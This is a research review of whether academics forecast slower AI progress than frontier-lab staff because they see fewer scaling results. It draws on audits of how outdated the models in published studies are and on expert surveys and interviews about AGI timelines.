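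Full records of large training runs take years to become available, so academics can study the training process in detail only on models several generations behind the frontier. Delphi's largest run in 2026 used about a third of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020. The Swiss model Apertus was almost three years behind Grok 4 in scale.

Techniques sometimes become public faster than that because a competitor publishes them. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own working method. Outsiders still didn't learn OpenAI's method, but they learned that the approach worked and could try it themselves.

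Researchers outside the companies mostly cannot learn the exact data mixtures, the failed experiments or the internal curves for reinforcement learning. Companies have commercial reasons never to publish them, and they may no longer matter by the time a former employee could discuss them freely. This information would be the most helpful for judging whether the present rate of progress can last.

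So if limited exposure does make academics more skeptical, the likelier reasons are that they never see the companies' internal trends or that they don't use the newest models even when they could. A delay of a few months in trying new models is an unlikely cause.

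## How old are the models that academic studies test?

The newest model in a typical academic study of language models is between nine and sixteen months old by the time the study comes out, depending on the sample of studies. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives the example of an Oxford University study in which people often got wrong health advice from AI. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2 by the time Axios covered the study.

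The age of the models studied matters for the exposure explanation because academics learn about AI partly from each other's papers. Anyone can pay to use the newest public models, but a professor who mostly reads about older ones may have an outdated idea of what AI can do.

### How far behind the best public model?

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the gap in capability rather than in months. They searched a scholarly database for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in fields like medicine, law, education and coding. A language model read the abstracts and listed the models each paper had tested. For 12,668 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor could compare the strongest model tested with the strongest public model at the time of the test.

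They took the scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. The index uses item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its usual form, the expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all the scores at once allows a comparison between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

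The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model. That is about the gap between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (9.92 points) or between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro (11.22 points). The best public model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. The first version of the audit, from May 2026, put the gap at 10.85 points.

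The table shows how much the result depends on which papers count and on how Gringras and Salahshoor filled in missing information. The last column converts points to months at 12.5 points a year.

| Papers or assumption | Median gap in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| All scored papers | 10.45 | 10 |
| Journal articles only | 12.63 | 12 |
| Papers on the preprint site arXiv only | 2.91 | 3 |
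| Only papers that state when they ran the test | 3.52 | 3 |
| Without papers that mention "ChatGPT" but no version | 7.49 | 7 |
| "ChatGPT" taken to mean the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 | 2 |

Nearly 1,900 of the scored papers named only "ChatGPT" as their main model, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5. They checked this assumption in 189 papers whose full text named the model. The actual model was stronger than GPT-3.5 in 119 of them, and the gap was the same in the other 70. Assuming that everyone used the best model in ChatGPT would understate the gap, because many researchers kept using older models after GPT-4o came out. An intermediate assumption, which assigns a model by date, gives a median gap of 9.01 points. The true median is therefore probably somewhat below 10.45.

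Missing test dates are a bigger problem. Only 18 percent of the papers with a readable full text gave one, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the rest tested their models 180 days before publication. If testing took place a year before publication instead, the median gap falls to 3.83 points. The small gap among papers that do state a date isn't conclusive, since their authors may be more careful than most. The papers with readable full texts also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024.

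On average the gap widened by 4.07 points a year, which means the tested models improved about two-thirds as fast as the best public ones. But it didn't widen steadily. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onward. This is probably because models of the GPT-4 generation stayed near the top for a long time, so researchers caught up, then fell behind again when companies released models trained to reason at length.

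### Older models, cheaper versions and weak settings

A study can understate what AI can do by using an old model, by using a cheap version when a stronger one is available, or by running the model without tools, careful prompts or extended reasoning. Gringras and Salahshoor tracked all of these, but their 10.45-point figure covers only the choice of model. The index uses each model's best score under any settings, so any loss from weak settings would add to that figure.

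One analysis found 4,014 papers in which researchers tested a model even though a stronger version from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. For example, some tested GPT-4o mini when they could have used GPT-4o. The median difference between the two versions was 12.63 points on a capability index. The comparison includes only papers for which a stronger version existed, so it is weaker evidence that academics choose cheap versions than it seems. About half of these papers also drop out when those that name only "ChatGPT", without a version, are removed, and the median difference is zero on a different capability index. Some researchers clearly test the weaker version, but how much this adds to the overall gap is uncertain.

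There is even less evidence on model settings, because most papers don't describe them. Among papers with a readable full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21 percent reported whether that feature was switched on. The rest may well have used extended reasoning without reporting it.

Gringras and Salahshoor assembled public results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, to show how much settings could matter. They started from a score of 80.8 percent and applied nine downgrades, such as an older model or no tools, which lowered it to 9.9 percent. They had to estimate six of the nine steps from loosely related results, and few studies would have all nine problems. The example makes it plausible that a badly set up test of a good model can mislead as much as a test of an old one.

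### How many months old?

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) and *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) use a simpler measure, the number of days between the release of the newest model a study tested and the date the study appeared. The table gives the medians, with the number of publications in parentheses.

| | Iacono, July 2025 to July 2026 | Gabashvili, 2023 to November 2026 |
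|---|---|---|
| All publications | 281 days (40) | 474 days (1,845) |
| Journal articles | 395 days (25) | 504.5 days (1,622) |
| Preprints | 56 days (14) | 218 days (143) |

Iacono chose the 40 records deliberately, to cover as wide a range of tasks and types of publication as possible. The sample is small enough for readers to check how Iacono coded every record. It can show that long delays occur in many kinds of research, but not how common they are. The overall median would have been lower if Iacono had picked more preprints. Gabashvili's sample is much larger but not random either, since it draws on four existing reviews and some additional searches, and more than three-quarters of it concerns health.

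In both samples, preprints test newer models than journal articles do, which also fits the results of Gringras and Salahshoor. But a recent preprint doesn't necessarily test recent models. Three of Iacono's preprints appeared on the same day in July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old.

Findings from old models can still be current. Iacono distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, meaning how well the conclusion holds after the technology changes. A study of whether students trust chatbots may stay informative for years, while a claim that AI can't do some task may become false with the next release. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores of 33.2 percent for GPT-4o and 74.9 percent for GPT-5, although the test setups differed.

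Researchers are replacing old models faster than they used to. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through about 108,000 papers that cited them, and counted how many papers each year used a model as a research tool instead of just mentioning it. Use typically rises after a model's release, peaks and then declines. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, compared with about a year and a half for models released in 2023.

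Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak. With each later release year, the lifespan was 23 percent shorter and the time to the peak 27 percent shorter. At that rate, a model released four years after another would last about a third as long. The figures for the newest models are unreliable, though. Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts, and a model from 2023 had only three yearly counts by the end of 2025. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so a good fit is little evidence that the curve is right.

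Researchers can switch models more often than before and still fall further behind the newest ones if companies replace their models even faster.

### Peer review, price, reproducibility and habit

Journ的 publication process seems to cause less than half of the delay between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. Gabashvili found usable submission dates for 545 journal articles. The newest model each article tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Peer review and production therefore added roughly 30 percent of the total. Among articles published after a newer model had replaced the one they tested, 81 percent were also submitted after the replacement.

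The real share could be higher, because some manuscripts had probably spent months at other journals that rejected them. The first version of *Frontier Lag* attributed about a quarter of the capability gap to peer review, but in the revised version Gringras and Salahshoor say that outside figures on publication delay can't establish peer review's share. More computing power would not make reviewers faster. Posting a preprint is free and avoids most of the review delay.

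Price is harder to judge. In the first version of their paper, Gringras and Salahshoor estimated that a top reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same company. This hardly matters for a small study. At an assumed price of $30 per million tokens, a test of 1,000 questions that uses 5,000 tokens per question costs $150. The cost becomes substantial when a model works on long tasks with tools, or when researchers repeat every question many times and compare a dozen models.

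Academics who can't afford such a test need money for API fees. More GPUs would not help them test a closed model. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders include API costs in research grants, but they don't estimate how much this would reduce the gap.

Some researchers have a good reason to prefer older open-weight models. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but if a company withdraws a closed one, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), a study of more than 5,000 papers, therefore treats open-weight models as never retired.

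A shortage of hardware matters most directly when researchers use open-weight models, because the largest ones need many GPUs. With a bigger cluster, a group could run a recent open model instead of a small or old one. But the need for reproducible models probably explains little of the overall delay. All 40 of Iacono's records included an OpenAI system, and only seven gave the exact version of a tested model, which is the least a reader would need to repeat the work. Trišović also found that a model's release year predicts its lifespan better than whether its weights are open.

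That leaves the months before submission, when researchers choose a model, get approval, run the study and write it up. Gabashvili could not separate these steps. Gabashvili found no clear sign that complicated studies, or studies with human judges, test older models, though one might expect them to because they take longer. The evidence on human judges is weak, since Gabashvili could classify only 40 percent of the studies.

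Habit may explain part of this delay. A group that has built its software and prompts around one model has little reason to switch partway through a study, and only three of Iacono's 40 records clearly reported repeating a test on a newer model. But none of the studies measured habit directly. A general reluctance to use AI is an unlikely cause, since MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes near-exponential growth in the use of AI models across science for well over a decade.

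### What do AI researchers themselves see?

Many of the papers in these samples come from medicine, law and education, and their authors aren't necessarily AI researchers. The papers closest to AI research seem to be more up to date. AI researchers post much of their work on arXiv, where Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of only 2.91 points, or about three months. The median gap for papers on scientific reasoning was 3.09 points. All these gaps are relative to public models, so they leave out the head start that company staff get from unreleased ones.

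The model tested in a paper is also weak evidence of what its author uses every day. Iacono, who works at Charles Sturt University in Australia, wrote the audit of aging evidence with the help of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released that same month. A professor can publish results on GPT-4o while using the newest model to write code. Finding out which models AI researchers use would require asking them, and none of these studies did.

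Old results could still mislead academics who read them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts state conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than about the model tested. Someone who reads only the abstract may not realize that the finding is about a model from the year before last. But Gringras and Salahshoor did not study how readers interpret these abstracts, so the effect on readers' beliefs and forecasts is unknown.

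Gringras and Salahshoor's data offer little support for the idea that old models make academic papers negative about AI. If they did, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available. Overall, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in those papers than in papers with positive conclusions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It was 0.90 points larger among journal articles and 1.72 points smaller among arXiv papers. Researchers may give newer models harder tasks, which could hide a real effect.

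## Do academics forecast slower AI progress than industry researchers?

Academics probably expect slower progress than people at frontier labs do, but the evidence for this is thin, since it comes mainly from 25 interviews. Larger surveys find little or no difference between academics and industry researchers as a whole. These surveys don't rule out a gap between academics and frontier labs, because they included few frontier lab staff or measured something other than expected speed of progress.

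### What 25 interviews show

Field and colleagues interviewed each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. They asked how AI systems might automate AI research and whether this could lead to an intelligence explosion, a loop of AI self-improvement that no longer needs people.

The table shows how each group saw the path to automated AI research. People who saw a clear path thought steady improvement of present methods would be enough, while those who saw major obstacles thought AI would need conceptual breakthroughs first.

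| Group | People | View of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier lab staff | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Former frontier lab staff | 4 | Mixed |
| Academics | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other industry and nonprofits | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

One frontier lab scientist thought a model that is very good at coding would already be most of the way to doing AI research. The scientist was willing to plan around a measured trend in which the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, after about five more doublings, or 20 months, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person 40 hours.

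A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field's direction. The student argued that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize such ideas in advance, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. In 15 of the interviews, researchers on both sides distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

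Academics' and industry researchers' forecasts overlapped a good deal. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, given enough compute and effort, while one frontier lab scientist expected change to be gradual. The doctoral student who doubted that AI would have groundbreaking ideas still expected it to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within one or two years, so skepticism about an intelligence explosion doesn't always mean expecting slow progress.

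Doubts about explosive growth were also common outside universities. Field and colleagues found technical objections to it in 16 of their 25 interviews. Only nine interviewees were academics, so at least seven of the objectors worked elsewhere. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

Academics also described a culture that discourages such forecasts. One professor called skepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a doctoral student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another student thought that most AI researchers don't think about the problem. Frontier lab staff said they regularly discuss it at work and that their leaders encourage this. Academics may therefore be less willing to forecast fast progress in public than they were in these anonymous interviews.

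Twenty-five people are too few to establish a difference between professions. Suppose that six of the seven frontier lab staff and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If the two professions held the same views, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

The sample was also unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, conference workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations, so the academics had probably thought more about automated AI research than most professors have. This could have made them more open to fast progress, but the search also covered papers that criticized the idea and may have brought in some committed skeptics. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, and they don't present the results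 as representative of AI researchers.

### Do researchers think scaling will be enough?

A much larger survey seems to show that academics are skeptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the full range of human abilities.

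AAAI (2025) reports that 67 percent of respondents (about 318 people) gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 percent (about 90) gave a corporate research environment. About 20 percent were students.

But the 76 percent figure combines the sectors, so it can't show whether they differ. The total would be the same if 76 percent of each group were skeptical, or if 38 percent of company researchers and 85 percent of everyone else were.

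The figure may also come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. For example, slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose embodied AI (systems such as robots). People who chose to answer questions about AGI may have had stronger views on it than the rest.

A researcher's specialty could matter as much as their employer. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Someone with that view will doubt that larger language models can reach AGI, whether they work at a university or a company.

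Severin Field, who also led the interview study, asked a similar question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and did compare the sectors. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for two of them.

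| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.40 | 2.29 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |

Academics had slightly more faith in existing methods than industry researchers did, the opposite of what the exposure explanation predicts. They also agreed slightly more that AGI was too far away to worry about. That fits the explanation better, but people can also agree with that statement because they have other priorities.

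The differences of 0.11 and 0.25 could easily be due to chance, because there were few industry respondents and answers varied widely. Field received 111 responses to 1,090 invitations, and the decimals in the averages suggest that only about 14 of the people who rated these statements worked in industry and about seven in AI safety. The safety researchers differed much more from the other groups, but most of them came from a single fellowship program.

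These results still make the AAAI survey weaker evidence for a gap. If industry researchers doubt existing methods about as much as academics do, finding that most academics are skeptical is little evidence of a difference between the sectors.

### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 the team contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied. A journal version followed in October 2025.

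One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The table gives each sector's median probabilities.

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
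| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues also asked directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was again 5 percent in both sectors.

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, but otherwise the sectors look almost the same. This is good evidence that they have similar views on the risks of AI, but poor evidence about how fast they expect AI to progress, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would arrive. Two people can both give a 5 percent chance of disaster while one expects HLMI in 2030 and the other in 2080. Medians can also hide differences, since many people answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10 percent.

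In the same survey, 1,714 people did answer a question about dates, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues compared these dates by where respondents had studied, how often other researchers had cited them and how long they had worked in the field, but not by sector. Neither citations nor time in the field made a significant difference.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymized responses, so anyone could compare the dates by sector if the file records where respondents worked. The wording of the questions would make that comparison very noisy. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Respondents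 also gave a combined date of 2047 for machines being able to do every task, but 2116 when asked separately about every occupation.

Grace and colleagues assigned the question wordings at random, so the wordings shouldn't favor either sector. But when rewording a question moves the answer by decades, a gap of three or four years between the sectors would be hard to detect and interpret.

The survey also asked about an argument close to the subject of the interviews, that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, while 47 percent of the 299 people who answered considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. Most people who publish at such conferences are academics, so academics as a group seem divided about an intelligence explosion rather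 than opposed to it, much like those in the interviews.

Older surveys don't establish whether academics expect human-level AI later than industry researchers do. According to Field, a study published in 2022 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that machine learning researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was 2060. That median covers all respondents together, so it can't show a difference between sectors.

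### Computer scientists and industry professionals in LEAP

The most direct evidence against a gap between academic and industry forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's panel of 339 experts, which includes 76 computer scientists, 76 industry professionals, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

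Unlike most surveys, LEAP consists mainly of forecasts that people can later check. For example, the median expert predicted that 18 percent of US work hours in 2030 would involve help from generative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each pair of expert groups on every question in the first three rounds for which one answer clearly implied more AI progress than another.

Of 408 such comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20 if the groups had the same views. The institute concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts largely predict similar futures. It noted that the results don't support the popular belief that employees of AI companies are more optimistic about fast progress.

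The 32 significant results are somewhat more than the 20 expected by chance, but the same people answered many related questions, so one unusual group of respondents could produce several of them. The four groups form six pairs, so only 68 of the 408 comparisons were between computer scientists and industry professionals.

The institute's method can detect large enough differences. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected less progress than the experts in 26 percent of forecasts and more in 4 percent. Those differences were easier to detect because the superforecasters were compared with all the experts together. Still, a large and consistent gap between the average computer scientist and the average industry professional would probably have shown up.

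The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. For instance, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least 50 percent of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10 percent or less. The group someone belonged to only weakly predicted which end of that range they would choose.

### Could LEAP have missed a gap with the frontier labs?

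LEAP's groups don't match the two sides of the exposure explanation very well. Only 41 of the 76 computer scientists are professors. The others are early-career researchers or hold research posts, some of them outside universities. Only 20 of the 76 people on the industry side work at one of five leading companies, and one of those companies is the chipmaker Nvidia.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that industry professionals outside the five companies make the same forecasts as academics. Then

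gap between industry and academia = share of industry at leading companies × gap between leading companies and everyone else

The share is 20/76, or about 26 percent, so roughly three-quarters of any gap with the leading companies disappears from the industry average.

Comparing two groups of about 60 people each, as in Wave 2, can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual forecasts spread around their average). For staff at the leading companies to create a difference that large between industry and academia, their forecasts would have to differ from everyone else's by 1.9 standard deviations. The average employee at those companies would then be more optimistic than about 97 percent of academics.

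A real gap could easily be smaller than that, and LEAP would probably not detect it. The survey is therefore good evidence that academics and industry professionals in general make similar forecasts, but weak evidence about frontier labs.

Later rounds covered topics closer to the dispute. One from November and December 2025 was about AI research and development, the subject on which Field and colleagues found the divide. But its published highlights, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, compare experts with superforecasters and the public, not academics with company staff. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents a round from April and May 2026 that included the timing of rapid AI progress.

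### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

One LEAP question drew particular criticism. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had never given such a probability. The institute had asked them what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. A panelist who is almost certain that 30 percent will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as one who thinks this only slightly more likely than not. By December 2, 2025, the institute had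 corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critic also thought that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Since there was no option for stagnation, skeptics may have felt pushed to forecast more progress than they otherwise would have. One of the report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so they could pick the slow scenario even if they expected less progress than it described, and that some people thought it had already come true.

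All groups answered the same question, so its wording doesn't obviously favor academics or industry. But it could hide a difference between them, because two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve may still agree about how a divided panel will vote. This affects only one question, though, and most of LEAP's forecasts concern measurable outcomes.

### AI company employees and economists

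*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared the forecasts of academic economists with those of people who work on AI. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals gave forecasts. Participants assigned a probability to each of three similar scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

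For most of their analysis, Karger and colleagues combined the industry and policy professionals into one group of "AI experts". The first three rows of the table show the range of the middle half of each group's answers. The remaining rows show median forecasts of annual US economic growth.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow AI progress by 2030 | 17–60% | 17–60% |
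| Chance of moderate AI progress by 2030 | 32–65% | 30–60% |
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | 7–20% | 5–20% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |

The two groups gave nearly the same range of answers about AI progress but differed much more about how rapid progress would affect the economy by mid-century. Karger and colleagues also found much less disagreement between groups than within them. They attributed most of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes to different beliefs about AI's economic effects, not about how fast AI would improve.

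This may explain part of academics' reputation for skepticism. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. His estimate depends heavily on how many tasks companies will find it profitable to automate, but a reader could easily take it as a forecast of slow technical progress.

The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the exposure explanation. Economists aren't AI researchers, so their answers don't show what computer science professors believe. Almost half of the AI experts work on policy, so the group's average could obscure a distinctive view among the 27 industry professionals.

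The industry professionals were probably closer to the frontier than LEAP's. Karger and colleagues looked for research and engineering staff at heavily funded AI startups and at organizations that had trained models with the most compute or had models at the top of public rankings. But they don't treat the 27 professionals as representative of AI company employees.

Few of the economists are likely to have trained a large model or seen an unreleased one, yet they still gave probabilities for AI progress similar to those of people who work on AI. If seeing scaling results strongly affected forecasts, the economists should have been clearly more skeptical.

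### What the surveys asked and who replied

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing answers to different questions. Researchers have asked whether present methods can produce AGI, when machines will do every task, whether the results will be good, and how much the economy will grow. A professor could think that language models will never reach AGI but still expect AGI by 2035 because someone will invent a better method. That professor would count as a skeptic in the AAAI survey but as an optimist in a survey about dates.

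The interviews and surveys contradict each other less than they seem to. Field and colleagues found disagreement over whether the path to automated AI research was clear, while LEAP's first three rounds were mostly about the use of AI in science, medicine and work. Frontier lab staff might expect AI research to speed up dramatically and still agree with everyone else that hospitals and drug regulators will be slow to change.

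Low response rates add to the uncertainty. About 14 percent of the people Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview. Grace and colleagues had a 15 percent response rate, and only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed their survey.

A low response rate distorts the comparison between sectors only if different kinds of people reply in each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. If skeptical professors ignore surveys about superhuman AI while skeptical company researchers answer them, academics will look more optimistic than they are, and the results will hide a real gap. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping the survey description in their invitations vague, and they found no sign of a large bias. However,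 AI Impacts found that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

Frontier lab staff may be especially hard to recruit. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average. That rate is generous for most academics but unlikely to attract a highly paid engineer. Confidentiality rules could also discourage the people who know most about unreleased models from making detailed forecasts.

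### Is the gap with industry or with the frontier labs?

Any gap is most likely between frontier labs and everyone else. In the interviews, people from nonprofits and from companies other than the frontier labs mostly saw major obstacles, which put them closer to the skeptical academics than to current frontier lab staff. Neither Field's earlier survey nor LEAP found a clear difference between academics and industry researchers.

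Public statements by the heads of frontier labs also fit this pattern. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that its median expert expects much less progress than lab leaders do.

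But a chief executive's prediction is weak evidence of what the company's researchers think, because executives have investors to persuade. Executives also disagree with one another. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, possibly toward the lower end of that range, which is later than Amodei's date. Many academics would find Hassabis's forecast reasonable.

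None of these studies measures how many years separate the average frontier lab researcher's forecast from the average professor's. A survey would have to treat frontier lab staff as a separate group and ask both groups for dates or probabilities for the same events. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation would take about 63 people in each group, roughly three times as many as LEAP has from its five leading companies.

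## Does seeing fewer scaling results make forecasters more skeptical?

If academics are skeptical because they have less exposure, four other things should also be true:

- Academics with more exposure should expect faster progress than academics with less.
- Any gap between academics and frontier lab staff should shrink once the labs publish their results.
- People who gain access to a new model should expect faster progress afterwards.
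- The groups should disagree most about technical questions for the next year or two, because unpublished results mostly concern the next few models.

The evidence comes from surveys designed for other purposes and from people who have described changing their minds. The cleanest test would be to ask the same academics for forecasts before and after showing them a frontier lab's private results, but nobody seems to have done this.

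### Do heavy users of compute expect more from it?

In the CSET survey, Gelles and colleagues found that people who had used more GPU-hours agreed more strongly that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade and would keep driving it over the next decade. We should expect this pattern if running large experiments convinces people that scaling works.

But the same correlation would appear if researchers' beliefs influenced how much compute they use. Someone who already thinks compute matters will choose projects that need a lot of it and apply for more. Gelles and colleagues suggest this kind of self-selection as a reason heavy users worry more about access. A researcher's topic could also influence both how much compute they use and how much they think it matters. People who train language models use many GPUs and work in a field where scaling has improved results, while people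 who prove theorems about learning may use none and have seen no such improvement. Giving the theorists more GPUs might not change their opinions.

The correlation covers both company researchers and academics, and it concerns the cause of progress rather than its speed. A professor could think compute will drive the next decade's progress and still expect that progress to be slow because compute is getting so expensive.

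A lottery would separate these possibilities. When a public computing program gets more good applications than it can serve, it could choose among them at random, then ask winners and losers for forecasts a year later. If the winners expected faster progress, access would be the likely cause. An easier step would be to ask forecasters which models they use and how often. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between individual experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts. Profession explains little of it, so exposure could still explain much of that disagreement.

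Some large differences between researchers' forecasts probably have little to do with exposure to scaling results. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and where people went to college is a poor guide to which scaling results they have seen since.

### What happened after ChatGPT

Two rounds of a survey of AI authors, about 14 months apart, come closest to a natural experiment. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two rounds. The table shows how the combined or median answers changed.

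| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50 percent chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than humans within two years of HLMI | 10% | 10% |

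The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. The survey expanded from two conferences in 2022 to six venues in 2023, but the new venues don't explain the change, because people who had published at the original two gave similar answers to the other respondents.

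Most people who publish at these venues are academics. They clearly forecast earlier dates when they see something impressive, as the exposure explanation requires. But we can't tell whether any gap between their forecasts and those from frontier labs shrank, because Grace and colleagues didn't compare dates by sector.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in 2020, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, before that year's survey. Neither brought the forecast date forward much. The forecasts moved earlier after researchers could talk to a chatbot and people around them were talking about it. This suggests that using a finished model, which takes very little compute, changes more minds than seeing scaling curves does.

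Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less. Across 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. If researchers had learned a lot about what AI would soon be able to do, these dates should have moved more. Part of the difference is that a date 38 years away can move earlier by more years than one eight years away. But some respondents may have become more optimistic about AI in general without learning much about specific abilities.

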